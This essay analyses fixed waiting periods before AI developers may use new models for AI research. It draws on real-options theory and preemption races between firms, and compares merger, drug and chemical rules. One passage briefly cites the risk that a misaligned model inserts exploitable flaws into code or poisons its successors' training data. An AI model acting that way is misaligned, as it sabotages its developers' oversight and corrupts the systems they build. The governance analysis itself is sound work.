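# Fixed waiting periods before adopting risky technology, and what they do to safety when rivals compete

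## What a fixed waiting rule is and what it is compared with

A fixed waiting rule forbids a firm from adopting, releasing or using a technology until a set length of time has passed. Suppose an AI developer under a 60-day rule finishes training a new model on 1 March. Its researchers want to use the new model to write code and design experiments for the next one, but they have to keep using the previous model until 30 April.

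US law already makes firms wait before they close a large merger, test a new drug on people or manufacture a new chemical. The idea is recent for frontier models, the most capable AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, made a speed limit on AI-driven AI research one of five principles for legislation. He suggests 60 to 90 days to begin with, in a passage quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). A delay gives a developer and its overseers time to find faults in a model before they do harm. It also gives rivals time to catch up, and a firm that fears this may skimp on the checks the delay was meant to allow. It is therefore open to dispute whether a wait fixed in advance makes competing developers safer.

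### Three ways to end a wait

A person with an infectious illness can stay at home for ten days, until a test comes back negative, or until a doctor says it is safe to go out. The ten days are a *fixed waiting horizon*, a period set in advance that must pass whatever happens in the meantime. The negative test is a *conditional trigger*, which ends the wait when a stated condition is met, whatever the date. The doctor uses case-by-case judgement, which no date or single test determines in advance.

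A fixed wait of ten days will be too long for some patients and too short for others, and it doesn't change when new information arrives. A trigger that ends the wait when a test is passed adjusts to the patient, but it is only as good as the test. A developer whose model passes immediately does not wait, while a test that no model can pass amounts to a ban. Case-by-case judgement allows decisions to reflect evidence that nobody foresaw, but this flexibility also makes them hard to predict and vulnerable to pressure. Lifland, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, thinks contested judgement calls about blocking models are more or less unavoidable for now, given the state of the science of risk assessment.

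Among competitors, it also matters whether a restraint applies to everyone at once. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) separates unconditional proposals for slowing AI, which apply the same restraint throughout, from conditional ones, which apply it only when, for example, a risk assessment calls for it. Ad hoc adjustments fall between the two. Conditional restraint can hold back one company and not another, or the same company one week and not the next. A fixed waiting period applies equally to all, and a rival that knows when it began can work out when it will end.

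Most real rules are mixtures. Under a *wait-then-commit rule*, a firm waits for a fixed period and then goes ahead unless somebody has found something bad. A *deployment lag* lets AI research use only models that are at least a set age. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) also allows a looser version, in which researchers may use a newer model if it is no more capable than the company's models that are already old enough. That would let a developer repair an old model without starting a new wait. It also contrasts lags with a "freeze", which bars any model above a chosen level of capability from AI research. A freeze has no end date, so somebody has to decide when to lift it.

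### The six parts of a waiting rule

Any waiting rule has to specify what starts the waiting period, how long it lasts, what firms may not do during it, who checks, which exceptions exist and what happens at the end. Two American rules, one on mergers and one on drug trials, have long specified all six. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains the merger rule in its guidance to companies. The Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011) contains the drug trial rule, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies.

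| Part | Large mergers | Trials of a new drug in people |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the clock | The firms complete their filing | The FDA receives the application |
| How long it runs | 30 days; 15 for a cash tender offer or a bankruptcy | 30 days |
| What firms may not do meanwhile | Close the deal | Give the drug to human subjects |
| Who checks | The FTC or the Department of Justice | The FDA |
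| Exceptions | Smaller deals and some purchases of shares, assets or land; the agencies may also end the wait early | The FDA may let the trial begin early |
| What happens at the end | The firms may close, unless the agency has asked for more information or a court has stopped the deal | The trial may begin, unless the FDA has ordered a hold |

In AI, each of these parts is harder to define. A merger filing arrives on a particular day, but the end of training is less clear. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) cites Anthropic's account of Claude Opus 4.6, which says that the company put several snapshots of the model into provisional internal use during late training and that more and more staff took them up. A waiting period that starts when training ends would start after that use had begun, so the rule would have to cover snapshots too. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI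 Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) observes that developers also keep adjusting the systems they use in-house. Someone must therefore decide which changes produce a new model with a new wait.

A nominal 30-day wait before a merger can become much longer. If the reviewing agency wants to know more, it sends both firms a "second request", and they may not close until they have substantially complied and a further period, typically 30 days, has passed. The length of the wait therefore depends partly on how fast the firms produce their documents.

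The rule forbids the developer in the opening example from using its new model for AI research. As Gould and Bostock (2026) point out in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, the research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. The rule also needs to define "AI research". *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists the tasks through which a model can shape its developer's later systems, including machine-learning engineering, model evaluation, safety research, maintaining core infrastructure and generating training data. If the ban left out training data, the developer could still use the new model to generate data for training its successor.

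Checking compliance is probably the hardest part. According to Lifland, auditors verifying a lag on internal use must confirm that none of the company's internal computing jobs runs the restricted model. To do this, they must distinguish internal jobs from customers' jobs and rule out that a publicly sold model is doing AI research that the company then uses internally. They must also account for all of the company's computing hardware, since an unmonitored data centre would defeat the other checks.

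Even sensible exceptions can undo a waiting rule. A developer might reasonably ask to use a new model at once for safety research or to repair a security hole. But much safety work also helps build better models, and the wider the exception, the more research a firm can claim it covers.

### Automatic permission or a decision

If the authorities have not responded by the end of a waiting period, approval may be either granted or refused by default, depending on the rule. The merger and drug-trial rules are both wait-then-commit rules that grant it. According to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), the merger waiting period expires automatically at 11.59 pm Eastern Time on the thirtieth day, unless the agencies have made a second request or sued, and no formal notice of clearance follows. An agency that still objects needs a court order. A drug trial may start thirty days after the FDA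 receives the application, unless the FDA has ordered a hold.

For new chemicals, by contrast, the US Environmental Protection Agency has had to make an affirmative safety finding before each one can go to market since June 2016, according to an agency progress report (EPA 2016). Under the statute, available on govinfo, a manufacturer must give at least 90 days' notice, and the agency must review that notice and issue a determination. The 90 days are a minimum, and the manufacturer must keep waiting if the agency has not decided by then.

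The two designs differ in who suffers when the checker is slow, short of staff or unsure. Automatic permission lets doubtful cases through unless the checker finds a reason to object and acts on it in time, so the public bears the risk. It also gives competitors a date they can plan around. When a decision is required, doubtful cases pile up and firms have to wait. This protects the public better in principle, but nobody can say beforehand how long the wait will be, and firms have a strong reason to press for a quick answer.

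### Buying, releasing and internal use

Discussions of waiting often conflate three actors in quite different positions: a firm that buys a technology, a developer that releases one, and a developer that uses its own model in-house.

Most of the economic theory concerns buyers. In the standard case in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002), a survey of that theory, a firm chooses when to install a new and better process. Hoppe's example is the basic oxygen furnace, a major advance in steelmaking. Engineers developed it in 1949, but no major American steel producer adopted it until 1964. Economists call such a gap an *adoption lag*. The steelmaker pays for the furnace and bears most of the loss if the furnace disappoints.

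A developer that releases a model earns money from customers, and much of the possible harm falls on those customers or on strangers. But release is public, so users report problems, researchers and journalists investigate, and competitors study the product closely.

*Internal deployment* is a developer's use of its own model inside the company, including for AI research, before or without public release. Kwon and Casper describe how much the internal system can differ from what customers get. Companies often run "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and an internal system may be able to change experimental code or launch training runs. Outsiders learn of this only if the company chooses to tell them. The reward also differs from that of a public release, because the developer gains faster research and therefore better models later.

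One company can do all of these things at once, even with one model. Charnock and colleagues therefore define internally deployed models by the tasks they perform, whether or not outsiders can also use them. This definition is more useful for a waiting rule on AI research. If the definition excluded models available to outsiders, a developer could put a model on sale on day five and use it for AI research on day six, because the model would no longer be "internal". Elifland and romeo distinguish lags that apply only to internal use from "uniform" lags that also apply to external use. Under an internal-only lag, a customer could do AI research with a model that its developer is not yet allowed to use for that purpose.

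Legal language is also unclear about what counts as deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the governance of internal use, found that "deploy" could in most cases mean more than public or commercial release. The European Union's AI Act uses the terms "placing on the market" and "putting into service", and the second term includes supplying a system for one's own use. Pistillo argues that this wording could bring in-house systems under the Act, except those used only for scientific research, but treats the question as open. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a proposed US federal law that Kwon and Casper examined, would be enforceable only once a company releases a system externally. A required wait before *release* would not restrict internal use. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available in-house for six months before the public did. A longer wait before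 release would have extended that period.

### A few ideas from economics

A choice is irreversible when a firm cannot undo it, or can do so only at a loss. The steelmaker cannot recover what it spent on installing the furnace. A developer can switch off a model quickly, but what the model has already contributed remains. Charnock and colleagues warn that a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could insert exploitable flaws into code or poison the training data of its successors. A firm that could easily undo any mistake could just try the technology, but because some mistakes are hard to undo, it gains something by keeping an irreversible decision open while it learns more. This gain is the *option value of waiting*, which real-options theory is meant to measure.

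It has to be weighed against the cost of getting a benefit later. The discount rate is how much less a firm values money next year than money today. At 10 per cent a year, putting off a gain by 60 days costs only about 1.5 per cent of it. The delay costs far more if the model will be out of date in six months, because 60 days is then a third of its useful life, or if a competitor takes the customers in the meantime.

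That last worry is about *first-mover advantage*, the extra profit or market share that goes to whoever adopts or releases first. It gives firms a reason for *preemption*, which means moving earlier than they would like so that a rival does not move first. A firm that has chosen its date in advance and cannot change it when rivals act has made a *precommitment*. A legally binding wait is similar, but it fixes only the earliest date, so firms can still move later.

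An externality is an effect on people who had no part in the decision, such as the harm an unsafe model does to the public. A developer that does not pay for this harm will tend to wait less than the public would want. Information can also spill over. In one group of models in Hoppe's survey, the first firm to adopt a technology shows the others how good it is, so each firm would rather another went first. *Free-riding on early adopters* means waiting so that others take the risk of finding out whether the technology is safe.

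An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each firm, such that no firm could do better by changing only its own choice. It need not be good for any of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two firms earn 3 each if both wait and 2 each if both hurry. If only one hurries, it earns 4 and the other earns 1. Each firm does better by hurrying, whatever the other does, so both hurry and earn 2 each, although they would earn 3 each if both waited.

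Suppose accidents do enough damage to reduce the lone hurrier's payoff from 4 to 2. Both waiting becomes an equilibrium, but both hurrying remains one too, so each firm would wait only if it trusted its rival to wait. That trust would depend partly on the *detection lag*, the time it takes to learn that the rival has stopped or has broken a rule. If the lag is longer than the 60-day wait, the firm finds out too late to respond.

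## What waiting is worth to a firm without rivals

Suppose a firm can adopt a technology for 100 and can't get the money back. The technology will be worth either 160 or 60 to the firm, with equal chance. If the firm adopts now, it gets 110 on average, for an expected gain of 10. If it waits a year to learn the technology's value, it can adopt only if the value is 160, for a gain of 60. Its expected gain is then 30 in a year's time, or about 27 today at a discount rate of 10 per cent. The option value of waiting is the difference between 27 and 10, or about 17.

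Waiting spares the firm a 50% chance of losing 40, which saves it 20 on average. It also delays the gain in the good case, which costs the firm a little under 3. The saving depends on the size of the loss in the bad case, and a larger gain in the good case hardly weakens the reason to wait. If the good case were worth 200, adopting now would be worth 30 and waiting about 45.

Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, works through a similar choice in which a firm that waits also loses a year's sales. A factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever, with no running costs. A widget sells for $100 now, but next year the price is equally likely to move to $150 or $50, and it will then stay there. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, building at once is worth $300 and waiting a year is worth $386. The firm should build at once only if the factory costs less than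 $642 or, at $800, if the chance of the higher price is above 88 per cent.

Business schools usually teach that a firm should invest whenever the expected gain is positive. That rule compares investing now with never investing, so it ignores the option of investing later. Waiting can be worthwhile even for a firm that doesn't mind risk. In Pindyck's example, a firm that insured itself against the price change in the futures market would still do better to wait, because the insurance wouldn't recover the cost of a factory that should not have been built.

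### A threshold for adopting

In these examples a single piece of news settles everything. More often a firm's estimate of what a technology is worth keeps moving, and no day arrives on which the uncertainty ends. The standard model of this problem comes from McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*. The value of the technology, V, moves up and down at random like a share price. The firm can pay a fixed cost, I, at any time to obtain it, and the opportunity never expires. The firm does best to adopt when V first reaches a threshold, V* :

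V* = I × b/(b − 1)

The number b depends on three things, and Pindyck gives the formula:

b = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √( [(r − δ)/σ² − 1/2]² + 2r/σ² )

Here r is the interest rate and σ is the volatility, which measures how widely V swings in a year. The payout rate, δ, is the income the firm gives up each year by not yet owning the technology, as a share of V. Since b is greater than 1, the threshold is always above the cost.

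The unused opportunity is worth a constant times V to the power b. At the threshold V*, the firm is indifferent between adopting and waiting, so this value must equal V − I, the gain from adopting. The two amounts must also change at the same rate as V changes, or the firm could do better by moving its threshold slightly. These two conditions determine the constant and V*.

If the interest rate r and the payout rate δ are both 4 per cent and volatility σ is 20 per cent, the terms in r − δ disappear and 2r/σ² equals 2. Then b = 1/2 + √(1/4 + 2) = 2, and the threshold is twice the cost. The firm should not adopt a technology that costs 100 until it looks worth 200. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

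| Change from the case above | b | Adopt when value reaches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 2.00 times cost |
| Volatility of 30 per cent | 1.57 | 2.76 times cost |
| Payout rate of 8 per cent | 3.56 | 1.39 times cost |
| A 20 per cent chance each year of losing the opportunity | 4.00 | 1.33 times cost |

Greater volatility lengthens the wait because the firm gains if V rises and can choose not to adopt if V falls. A higher payout rate shortens it because the firm gives up more income for each year it delays. The last row accounts for the chance that the firm loses the opportunity, for example because a rival takes the market first. It follows McDonald (1998), *Real Options and Rules of Thumb in Capital Budgeting*, in adding the yearly chance of loss to both the interest rate and the payout rate.

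An AI model that will be out of date in a year or so has a high payout rate, because it earns most of its income early. At a payout rate of 100 per cent a year, the threshold for going ahead is only 13 per cent above cost, even with volatility of 50 per cent. A developer that considers only its own profits may therefore have little reason to wait, even when those profits are very uncertain.

The firm in this model cannot say in advance when it will adopt, and it may never adopt. McDonald and Siegel note in their 1982 working paper that V may never reach the threshold if its expected growth is less than half the square of its volatility. In the case where the threshold is twice the cost, V has no expected growth, and a firm that starts with a technology worth exactly its cost has only an even chance of ever adopting it. The opportunity is still worth 25 for every 100 of cost. If the firm instead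 had to fix a single date on which to either adopt the technology or give it up for good, it should choose a date about 12 years away, and the opportunity would be worth only about 17.

### A fixed wait or a wait for news

The technology that costs 100 and is worth either 160 or 60 can also be used to compare a fixed waiting horizon with a conditional trigger more closely. Suppose the news now arrives at a random time, after a year on average, and a long wait doesn't make it any more likely to come soon. The firm discounts continuously at 10 per cent a year.

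Under the trigger, the firm waits for the news, then adopts the technology if the news is good and drops it if the news is bad. This policy is worth 30/1.1, or about 27, the same as when the news took exactly a year.

The alternative is a wait-then-commit rule with a wait of T years. The chance that no news has come by the end is e^(−T). If news has come, the firm can expect 30 on average. If it hasn't, the firm adopts blind and can expect 10. The rule is therefore worth

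e^(−0.1T) × (30 − 20e^(−T))

This value is greatest when e^(−T) equals 3/22, so the best fixed wait is almost exactly two years and is worth about 22. About 14 per cent of the time, the firm still adopts without knowing whether the technology is good or bad, and half of those adoptions are bad.

The fixed rule is worth about 5 less than the trigger. About 3 of this is lost because the firm must wait out the two years even when good news arrives early. The other 2 is lost because the firm commits at the end even if it has heard nothing. It could avoid that loss by continuing to wait, but then it would no longer have a fixed date.

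A firm loses little by getting the length of the wait slightly wrong. A wait of one year is worth about 20 and a wait of three years about 21. But a wait achieves little if it is much shorter than the time the news takes to arrive. A 60-day wait is worth only about 13, and the firm adopts blind 85 per cent of the time. If the news came every 30 days on average, the same wait would be worth about 27, and the firm would adopt blind only 14 per cent of the time.

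A fixed wait is best when the news comes on a known date. If a trial's results will arrive in exactly one year, adopting sooner means adopting without them, and adopting later wastes time. A fixed date also means that nobody has to decide whether the news has arrived. A 60-day rule would make good sense for these reasons if the important tests of a new model took 60 days and could not start before the waiting period did.

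The comparison so far has assumed that the trigger is reliable. If the trigger is instead a test that more than about 27 per cent of bad technologies pass, it is worth less than the two-year wait with accurate news. This matters for AI because developers have a reason to look for tests that their models will pass. A fixed wait is harder to manipulate, but it does not help if the evidence gathered during it is equally poor.

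### Why firms use rules of thumb

Few managers calculate b. Many set a maximum *payback period*, investing only if they expect to earn back the cost within, for example, five years. Others use a *hurdle rate*, a minimum yearly return that is often well above what the firm pays for its money. McDonald cites a 1987 survey by Summers in which 23 per cent of the responding firms discounted future income at more than 19 per cent.

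Finance textbooks advise against both rules. McDonald argues that the rules persist because they make firms wait, and that managers probably copy whatever seems to have worked in their own companies and others. The correct calculation is also hard, because it needs a discount rate for each project and economists don't agree on how to estimate one.

In one of McDonald's cases, the interest rate is 8 per cent, the discount rate is 12 per cent, volatility is 40 per cent and income is not expected to grow. A firm should then wait until a project that costs 100 is worth 200. Under a five-year payback rule, it invests when yearly income reaches 20, which makes the project worth 167. That is too early, but if the project is now worth exactly its cost, the opportunity to invest is still worth 24 under this rule, or 96 per cent of the 25 it is worth under the best rule.

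The loss is small because the value of waiting changes slowly near the best threshold. In the earlier case, where the best threshold is twice the cost, a firm that adopts at 1.5 times cost gets 89 per cent of the available value, and one that adopts at 2.5 times cost gets 96 per cent. But a firm that adopts at 1.1 times cost gets only a third. McDonald finds more generally that waiting too long usually loses less value than moving too soon. Across the cases he examined, the rules generally captured at least half of the option value and often as much as 90 per cent.

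These rules work worst when volatility is low, because a firm then has little reason to wait but must wait anyway. McDonald also warns that too much delay could be harmful for "platform investments", which open up further profitable investments. Using a new AI model for AI research seems to qualify, since much of the return comes from the better models that follow.

A five-year payback rule requires a project's expected income to repay the investment within five years. It doesn't fix how long the firm waits before investing. A firm that uses the rule may invest tomorrow or never, depending on whether and when the expected income looks high enough. McDonald's results therefore support rough triggers more than fixed dates.

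### When the harm falls on other people

All of this concerns losses the firm itself would bear. McDonald and Siegel's working paper opens with the example of a government considering a canal through Everglades National Park. The cost includes the lost use of the park for recreation, and the government cannot restore the ecology afterwards. A private canal company might leave that loss out of its calculation.

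A firm that ignores harm to others may see no point in waiting. Suppose a technology costs 100 and is equally likely to be worth 160 or 110 to the firm, but in the second case does 100 of harm to other people. The firm profits in both cases, so learning which one holds would not change its decision. Adopting now is worth 35 to it, and waiting a year is worth about 32. For society, adopting now is worth −15, while waiting a year and adopting only in the harmless case is worth about 27. A mandatory one-year wait would not secure that 27 unless someone also had the power to stop the firm from adopting in the harmful case.

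In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study how fast a whole economy should adopt a technology that might be dangerous. Each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new one may cause a disaster. If it does, it will then do damage wherever firms use it, and some sectors will be unable to switch back. As time passes without a disaster, people come to think one less likely.

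In each sector, a hypothetical planner who counts all the harm weighs the extra output from using the new technology now against the expected loss from a disaster. That loss depends on how likely a disaster is, how likely the sector is to be stuck with the technology, and how much damage the technology would then do. The chance of disaster falls over time and the advantage of the new technology grows, so every sector eventually adopts it if no disaster has happened. The least dangerous sectors adopt it first.

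In this model, the planner can work out every adoption date at the start. The only news that could arrive before a sector's date is the disaster itself, and the planner grows more confident at a predictable rate as long as it doesn't happen. A wait-then-commit rule is therefore the best possible rule. In the earlier example, good and bad news were equally likely to be late, so the firm learned nothing from the absence of news, and a fixed date worked poorly compared with waiting for news.

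In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the new technology has a 20 per cent chance of leading to disaster. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to appear, and half of the sectors using the technology then cannot return to the old one. The damage is between one and five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2 per cent a year. If the new one improves by 2.6 per cent a year, the first sector adopts it after about 18 years, by their formula, and full adoption takes about 40. If it improves by 3.8 per cent, the first sector adopts it after about 9 years, but full adoption takes almost 60. The faster-improving technology is therefore adopted sooner but takes longer to reach every sector.

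The total wait is longer for a better technology for two reasons. First, in the model, a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Second, faster growth puts more of the benefit far in the future, so a short delay now matters less. The result depends on the first reason, which is an assumption. Acemoglu and Lensman's online appendix shows that if damage stays constant as the technology improves, faster growth should lead to faster adoption.

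These waits are much longer than the ones proposed for frontier AI. With the same numbers, 60 days without a disaster would lower the estimated chance of one only from 20 to about 19.9 per cent. The model therefore gives little support for waiting 60 days to become confident that no disaster will happen. Such a wait has to be justified by evidence that arrives much faster, such as test results.

Private firms in the model adopt too early. In one illustration, a firm whose technology does damage worth four times its output bears half of that damage. Full adoption then takes about 30 years with the slower-growing technology and 40 with the faster one. A tax set separately for each sector could correct the timing, but the government would need detailed knowledge of the possible harms. A single tax for all sectors can delay adoption but can't change the order in which sectors adopt, which is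 a serious weakness if the most dangerous uses are also the most profitable.

Acemoglu and Lensman therefore consider what they call a regulatory sandbox. Sectors with low potential harm may adopt whenever they like, and the others must wait until a set date. They prove that, when firms bear less than the full damage, some policy of this kind is better than no regulation. The best date balances the harm from sectors that would use the technology too early against the benefits lost in sectors that could already use it safely. This is the clearest theoretical support for a fixed waiting horizon, but it shows only that a good date exists, and a badly chosen one could still be worse than no regulation. The model also has a single representative firm in each sector, so it doesn't cover races between rivals.

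A more basic objection is to Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that people learn about harm at the same speed whether or not anyone is using the technology. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, argues that the case for delay is sensitive to this assumption. If harms come to light only through use, people learn nothing about them by waiting.

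Gans's 2024 manuscript sets this out in a two-period model. In an example with invented numbers, a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, if it is dangerous, does harm of 4. It has a 28 per cent chance of being dangerous, and a planner values the second period at 0.9 of the first. The expected harm is 1.12, so a planner who could learn nothing would refuse to adopt.

Suppose that full use in the first period reveals whether the technology is safe, and that the planner can withdraw it. Adopting loses 0.12 on average in the first period, but there is a 72 per cent chance of continuing safely in the second, which is worth 0.65 today. The total is 0.53, so the planner should adopt at once in order to learn. If adoption is permanent, full use loses about 0.23 over the two periods, and the planner does best by adopting at about 42 per cent of full scale, which is worth 0.03. If a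 laboratory could find out in one period whether the technology is safe, without any use, waiting would be worth 0.65, more than adopting at once in either case.

Gans compares planners who can learn with a planner who can't. An optimist would adopt even without learning more, and a pessimist wouldn't.

| How harm comes to light | If the planner can reverse adoption | If the planner cannot reverse adoption |
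|---|---|---|
| Through use | Learning speeds up adoption | Optimists slow down; pessimists may speed up |
| Through testing without use | Learning makes no difference to early adoption | Optimists slow down; pessimists do not change |

Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early use might help people learn, and they leave limited experiments of this kind to future work. The disagreement is therefore mostly about which description fits a particular harm. Gans thinks laboratory testing works well for things that behave the same way outside the lab, as many drugs and physical products do, but less well when the effects depend on how people respond. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short trial and still change behaviour once many people use it.

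Both descriptions probably apply to AI research. A developer can test a new model for hidden sabotage before relying on it, but some faults may appear only when the model works for weeks on real projects. A total ban on use would prevent people from finding those faults. An internal-only lag, with the model already on sale, would reveal some of them during the wait, but customers would bear the risk.

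## How the threat of a rival moving first shortens the wait

McDonald's calculation treats a firm's rivals as a fixed chance each year that the opportunity will disappear. But a rival also chooses a date, and it will choose an earlier one if it expects the firm to move early. The outcome depends heavily on whether either firm can change its date after seeing what the other has done.

The two founding models of the problem make opposite assumptions about whether a firm can respond to its rival's decisions. Reinganum (1981), in *On the diffusion of new technology*, studied two firms that learn of a cheaper way to make their product. The cost of installing it falls over time, but a firm that waits may lose profits to a rival that adopts first. Each firm picks its adoption date at the start and keeps to it. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New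 Technology*, let each firm watch the other and respond at once. Voudon (2019), in *Technology Adoption under Asymmetric Market Structure*, suggests treating the difference as a delay in information, which is infinite in the first model (precommitment) and zero in the second (preemption).

### Dates that firms can and cannot change

*Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty* (Steg, 2016) gives an example in which two identical firms earn nothing until they adopt a technology. With all amounts multiplied by 100, the technology costs 100 today and its price falls by about 8 per cent a year. The interest rate is 2 per cent. A firm earns 3 a year while it is the only adopter, and each firm earns 1.2 a year once both have adopted.

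Waiting another year saves a firm about 10 per cent of the current price, because the price falls by 8 per cent and the firm earns 2 per cent interest on the money it hasn't spent. The first adopter should move when this saving has fallen to 3 a year, the amount it would gain by adopting. That happens when the price reaches 30, after 15.0 years. The second adopter would gain only 1.2 a year, so it should wait until the price reaches 12, after 26.5 years. If the firms can commit to dates in advance, these dates are an equilibrium, although the model does not determine which firm goes first. The first adopter's plan is worth 35.8 today and the second adopter's is worth 28.3.

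The follower would rather lead, but if it planned to adopt in year 14, the leader would still adopt in year 15. The follower would then pay nearly three times as much for the technology in return for one year as its only user.

Now suppose that the firms can respond to each other. If firm B adopts just before year 15, firm A has not yet paid for the technology and can change its plan. As the second adopter, A does best to wait until year 26.5, so B gains more than 11 years as the only adopter by moving slightly earlier. A can foresee this and plan to move earlier still, and B can do the same. The threat works because adoption is irreversible, so A knows that B will not back out.

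The firms stop moving the first purchase earlier once it reaches 7.2 years, when the technology still costs 56. At that date, leading and following are both worth 28.3, so neither firm prefers either role. Fudenberg and Tirole call this *rent equalization*. The leader has lost all its extra profit by buying too early, without leaving the follower any better off than before.

The preemption date comes from two curves. L(t) is the value today of adopting first at time t, and F(t) is the value to the other firm of following at its own best date, T. The two firms earn the same before t and again after T. The curves therefore differ only in what the firms earn between those dates and in what they pay:

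L(t) − F(t) = (m − n) × (e^(−rt) − e^(−rT))/r − [k(t) − k(T)]

Here m is the yearly income of a firm that has the technology to itself, n is the yearly income of the firm left behind, r is the interest rate and k is the cost of adopting, discounted to today. Early on, L is below F because the technology is expensive. The preemption date is the first time the curves meet, when the extra income from leading equals the extra cost of buying early. In Steg's example, both amounts are 41.6 at year 7.2. L then rises above F, peaks at year 15.0 and falls to meet F at year 26.5.

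### A race between two AI developers

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, applies this reasoning to two developers that start work at the same time. In the example, a model's quality after time t is 1 − e^(−t), so it improves quickly at first and then more slowly towards a maximum of 1. The discount rate is 0.1. The first developer to release gets 70 per cent of the market and the second 30 per cent. The unit of time is arbitrary, so only the ratios between the dates matter.

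A developer without a rival would choose the release date t that maximises e^(−0.1t) × (1 − e^(−t)). The best date is the natural logarithm of 11, or about 2.40. At that date, quality is 91 per cent and the release is worth 0.715. If two developers both waited until then, each would get half of this value. But a developer that expected its rival to wait could release just before 2.40 and get 70 per cent of the value instead of half.

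The rival can reason in the same way, so the planned date becomes earlier. A developer that has lost the lead no longer has a reason to hurry. It waits until time 2.40 and gets 30 per cent of 0.715, or about 0.21. Leading at time 0.38, when quality is only 32 per cent, is worth the same amount.

| Release dates | Payoff to one developer | Payoff to the other |
|---|---|---|
| Both at 2.40 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
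| One just before 2.40, the other at 2.40 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| One at 0.38, the other at 2.40 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Both at 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Qi is wrong to conclude that both developers release at time 0.38, because either could raise its payoff from 0.15 to 0.21 by waiting until 2.40. In Fudenberg and Tirole's race, one firm leads at the preemption date and the other follows much later. Qi also derives 0.38 from an equation in which the follower waits until 2.40.

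The correction roughly halves the harm in the example, because only one developer releases an immature AI system. It also undermines one of Qi's pieces of evidence. xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released systems within about two weeks in November 2025, which Qi takes as striking confirmation of the model, but the corrected model predicts a long gap between releases. The cluster would fit better with a later stage of Fudenberg and Tirole's game, when the best response to a rival's adoption is to adopt immediately.

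The main result still holds: the threat of a rival brings the first release forward from 2.40 to 0.38. Qi also calculates that a planner who counted the harm to the public would release at 2.64. A lone developer that ignored this harm would release only slightly earlier, at 2.40, so most of the rush in this example comes from rivalry.

Even a small first-mover advantage has a large effect under Qi's assumptions, as the same calculation shows for other market shares.

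| Share of the market for the first to release | Preemption date | Quality at that date | Payoff to each developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 per cent | 1.67 | 81 per cent | 0.35 |
| 55 per cent | 1.05 | 65 per cent | 0.32 |
| 60 per cent | 0.72 | 51 per cent | 0.29 |
| 70 per cent | 0.38 | 32 per cent | 0.21 |
| 80 per cent | 0.20 | 18 per cent | 0.14 |

These effects are so large because market shares in this setup depend only on who releases first, so a lead of one day is worth as much as a lead of one year. The follower gets only 30 per cent of the market, even though its model is almost three times as good as the leader's was at release. If customers switched to the better model, rivals would have much less reason to hurry.

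There are also more than two frontier developers. Qi finds that extra firms bring the first release forward, and in the example a third firm moves the date from 0.38 to 0.17. That figure assumes that the leader still gets 70 per cent and the others split the rest equally. Fudenberg and Tirole found that rent equalization does not hold in general for larger groups, and Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler (2014), in *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games*, warn that intuition from two-player games may not apply to games with more players. Precise dates from a two-firm model are therefore a poor guide to the AI industry, although the pressure to release before a rival is probably real.

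### When the gain from going first is small

Fudenberg and Tirole also found that firms can sometimes wait together for a long time. Steg gives a second set of numbers for this case. Each firm now earns 0.6 a year with the old technology but loses this income if only its rival adopts the new one. A firm that has the new technology to itself earns 2.2 a year instead of 3, and everything else stays the same.

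If both firms adopt together, each gains only 0.6 a year, so they do best to wait 35.2 years, until the price falls to 6. Waiting together is worth 41.9 to each firm. A firm that wanted to go first would do best to adopt at 22.9 years, but its rival would follow at 26.5. Less than four years alone would not make up for buying earlier, so going first is worth only 41.0. After year 26.5, a rival would follow at once, so going first would gain nothing and neither firm has a reason to break the joint wait.

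Firms in this market could still race. If each firm expects the other to rush, one adopts at 13.1 years and the other at 26.5, and each gets a payoff of about 35. Fudenberg and Tirole consider the late joint adoption more reasonable because both firms prefer it.

This joint wait would be impossible if the firms had to commit to adoption dates in advance. A firm whose rival was certain to adopt in year 35.2 could adopt at 22.9 and have more than 12 years alone, which would be worth 45.7, more than waiting. The firms would end up adopting at 22.9 and 26.5 years. The ability to respond therefore hurts the firms when the gain from leading is large, because it starts a race, and helps them when the gain is small, because it deters one. It can deter a race only if firms notice quickly that a rival has moved, since a longer detection lag gives a firm that breaks the wait more time alone.

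Qi's market has no such joint wait if the leader's share is above 50 per cent. The leader keeps its larger share however soon the rival responds, so the prospect of a quick response doesn't deter a firm from moving first. Whether AI developers could wait together without a binding rule depends heavily on how long the leader's advantage lasts after rivals catch up.

### When returns are uncertain

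Uncertainty gives a lone firm a reason to wait. Competition can destroy this option value, but it doesn't always. In *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, Weeds (2000) considers two firms that could each start a research project. The first to make the discovery gets the patent, whose value rises and falls at random. A firm that starts first may make the discovery before its rival has begun, but starting also makes waiting riskier for the rival, so the rival starts sooner. Both firms may therefore hold back for fear of setting off a patent race. Weeds compares them to long-distance runners who stay in a pack at a moderate pace until one breaks away near the end.

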